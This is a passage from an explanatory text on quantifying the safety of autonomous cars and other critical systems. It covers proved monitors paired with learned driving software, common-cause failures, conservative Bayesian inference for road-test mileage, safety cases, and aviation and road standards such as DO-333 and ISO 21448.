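1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so a failure requires that A fail and B be imperfect.
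2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and it makes A no more or less likely to fail on today's demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

This gives

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one demand in 10 million. About 30,000 test demands without a failure could support the figure for A, whereas testing the pair directly to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million.

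For the following car, channel A could be the learned driving software and channel B a proved monitor that brakes when the gap is too short. Waymo's cars similarly have an independent layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo describes that layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it would be hard to claim that it might be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication therefore does not apply to it, although the layer may prevent many accidents.

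### Where would one in a thousand come from?

The weak point of the example is p_B. A particular channel either has a fault or does not, so it is not obvious what a probability of 10⁻³ describes. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar projects might have produced for the same problem, using the same methods and checks. p_B is then the share of those programs that have a fault.

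On that reading, a track record could in principle supply the number. The formula for clean records requires about 3,000 comparable verified programs, all free of faults after long use. Nobody has such a collection. Testers also found 16 bugs around the proved parts of three distributed systems, which is not encouraging, though those systems were much larger than a braking monitor.

A valid proof isn't enough to make a channel perfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong. To estimate the probability that the channel is imperfect, the assessor has to consider the whole trusted base, how simple the channel is, and how much of it the proof covers. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assigning them, and they use 10⁻² in their own example. With that value, the bound above becomes one in a million instead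 of one in 10 million.

Testing channel B does little to rule out very rare faults. Suppose the assessor initially gives B a 1% chance of being imperfect. If an imperfect B would fail on one demand in 1,000, then 5,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about 1 in 15,000. If it would fail on only one demand in a million, the same tests leave the chance at almost 1%. A fault that rare would usually do no harm unless it caused failures on the same demands as A's faults, as the second step of the argument assumes.

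If a test of the finished channel reveals a failure, it disproves the claim that the channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby require the developers to replace the channel entirely, since a team that wrongly claimed the channel had no faults cannot just fix one and repeat the claim.

### Mistakes that both channels share

The multiplication also assumes that nothing can defeat both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes the channels have in common, such as a mistaken requirement:

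P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

British nuclear assessors do not accept values of C below about 10⁻⁵, because they think some doubt about such causes always remains. With the earlier numbers, the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, or about one in 100,000. C is a hundred times larger than the product, so making the proof ten times more trustworthy would change the total by less than 1%.

On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, a shared mistake disabled both the fuel control and the low-fuel warning. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one was "healthier". The one in use had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers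 had failed. Both problems came from the designers' wrong idea of a healthy computer. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have raised the alarm much earlier. More generally, they want a monitor to check properties taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, because components often meet their own requirements while the system fails.

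In a car, the most common shared cause is likely to be perception, since a monitor that relies on the driving software's cameras will miss the same lorry. In Littlewood and Rushby's version of their formula for monitors, a rate M for shared parts such as sensors replaces C. Suppose the driving software would cause a collision once in 10,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the shared cameras miss something vital once in a million hours. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over 90% of it comes from the cameras, so giving the monitor a separate radar would help more than a better proof.

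A monitor can also cause accidents. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had been designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data and reset the electronics. It worked as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. In a car, a false alarm could trigger emergency braking with a lorry close behind, so an assessor must add the risk of false alarms to the risk of missed ones.

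This affects which data a manufacturer needs to collect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied monitors that decide whether to allow a planned movement. They found that a log that records only "success" or "failure", without separating missed dangers from false alarms, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. False alarms are also hard to identify, because analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the monitor had not braked.

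### Starting the road tests with some confidence

Proof and road tests can also be combined by treating the proof as a reason for confidence before road testing begins. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues does this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor makes only one or two statements that the evidence supports, rather than stating a probability for every possible accident rate as ordinary Bayesian statistics would require. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements.

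Suppose that, before any road tests, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate is at most 0.01 per 100 million miles, about a hundred times better than human drivers. The least favourable arrangement puts that 90% exactly at 0.01 and the remaining 10% just above the human rate of 1.09. The odds in the car's favour are then 9 to 1, and a 95% probability requires 19 to 1. About 69 million miles without a death would be enough to shift them that far, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. (The comparison is loose, because this 95% is a probability that the car is safe enough, while theirs describes how surprising the test results would be if it were not.)

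The required mileage is 273 million miles if initial confidence is 50%, so the proof removes almost none of the testing, but it falls to zero if initial confidence is 95%. The argument therefore depends on how the assessor justifies the initial figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similarly verified systems turned out to have no safety faults, then lowering it somewhat to be prudent. This requires the same track record that p_B needed, and nobody has that record yet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method can reduce testing to a feasible level only if confidence is already fairly high.

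### Putting the argument on paper

An engineer writes all this down in a safety case for someone else to check. Littlewood and Rushby describe a safety case as starting with the losses to be avoided and how often people would tolerate them. The case then divides each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly.

For the following car, the top claim might be that it hits the vehicle ahead less than once in 10 million hours on dry motorways at up to 25 metres per second. A claim for each type of accident in the earlier table would sit below it. Track measurements and fleet data would support the claim about brakes, and the refinement and compiler proofs would support the one about code. The theorem prover's certificate and the name of a person who had read the proof's assumptions would support the claim about the proof. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, facts that would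 undermine a step. For example, if all the track measurements came from cars with new tyres, the claim about brakes fails, however good the rest of the argument is.

Writing the case does not make any piece of evidence stronger. What it can do is expose a claim that has none.

### How aviation gives credit for proof

Civil aviation has the clearest rules on when a proof may replace a test. Its main software standard, DO-178C, lists objectives that developers must meet, and sets more of them for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. DO-333, a supplement published with it in 2011, lets developers use formal methods to meet many of these objectives. For instance, a developer could prove that a function calculates the right distance for every input instead of testing it on selected inputs.

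The supplement requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and requires the developer to justify every assumption. A proof about source code counts towards the machine code only if the developer also shows that compilation preserves the property. Measuring which parts of a program the tests exercise normally provides evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. If proofs replace those tests, the developer needs other evidence of both.

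DO-333 lets proof replace some testing, but developers must still run tests on the computer that will fly, because a proof about the code relies on assumptions about that computer's timing, memory and connections. The supplement gives credit for using proof to reduce the second of the four types of accident, and the tests on the computer check the proof's assumptions.

Littlewood and Rushby cite an aviation guideline that also gives credit for a simple monitor. If a function needs level A, the highest level of assurance, its main channel can be developed to only level C as long as its monitor meets level A. They think their formulas could provide a mathematical basis for such rules.

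### What the road standards ask for

Automated driving has no equivalent of DO-333. Salako and Muhammad describe four documents that cover different aspects of its safety, none of which requires a mathematical proof. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. It rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. ISO 21448 covers cars that do the wrong thing without having a fault, such as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, and UL 4600 sets out how to structure and examine the safety case.

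ISO 21448 includes a calculation much like the one at the start of this section. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes needlessly. The target is for this to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If traffic statistics showed one such collision per 500,000 miles (an invented figure), the system would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without braking needlessly. The standard also requires the tests to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, including dangerous ones nobody has yet identified, and requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system after it goes on sale.

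Betschinske and colleagues then reviewed the published proposals for reducing the mileage. They found that all had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace road testing. The difficulty grows with the level of automation. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggested that cars whose drivers may stop watching the road need about as much test driving as today's driver-assistance systems, which require drivers to keep watching. Betschinske and colleagues point out that calculating the distance for the more automated cars in the same way gives a figure too large for anyone to drive.
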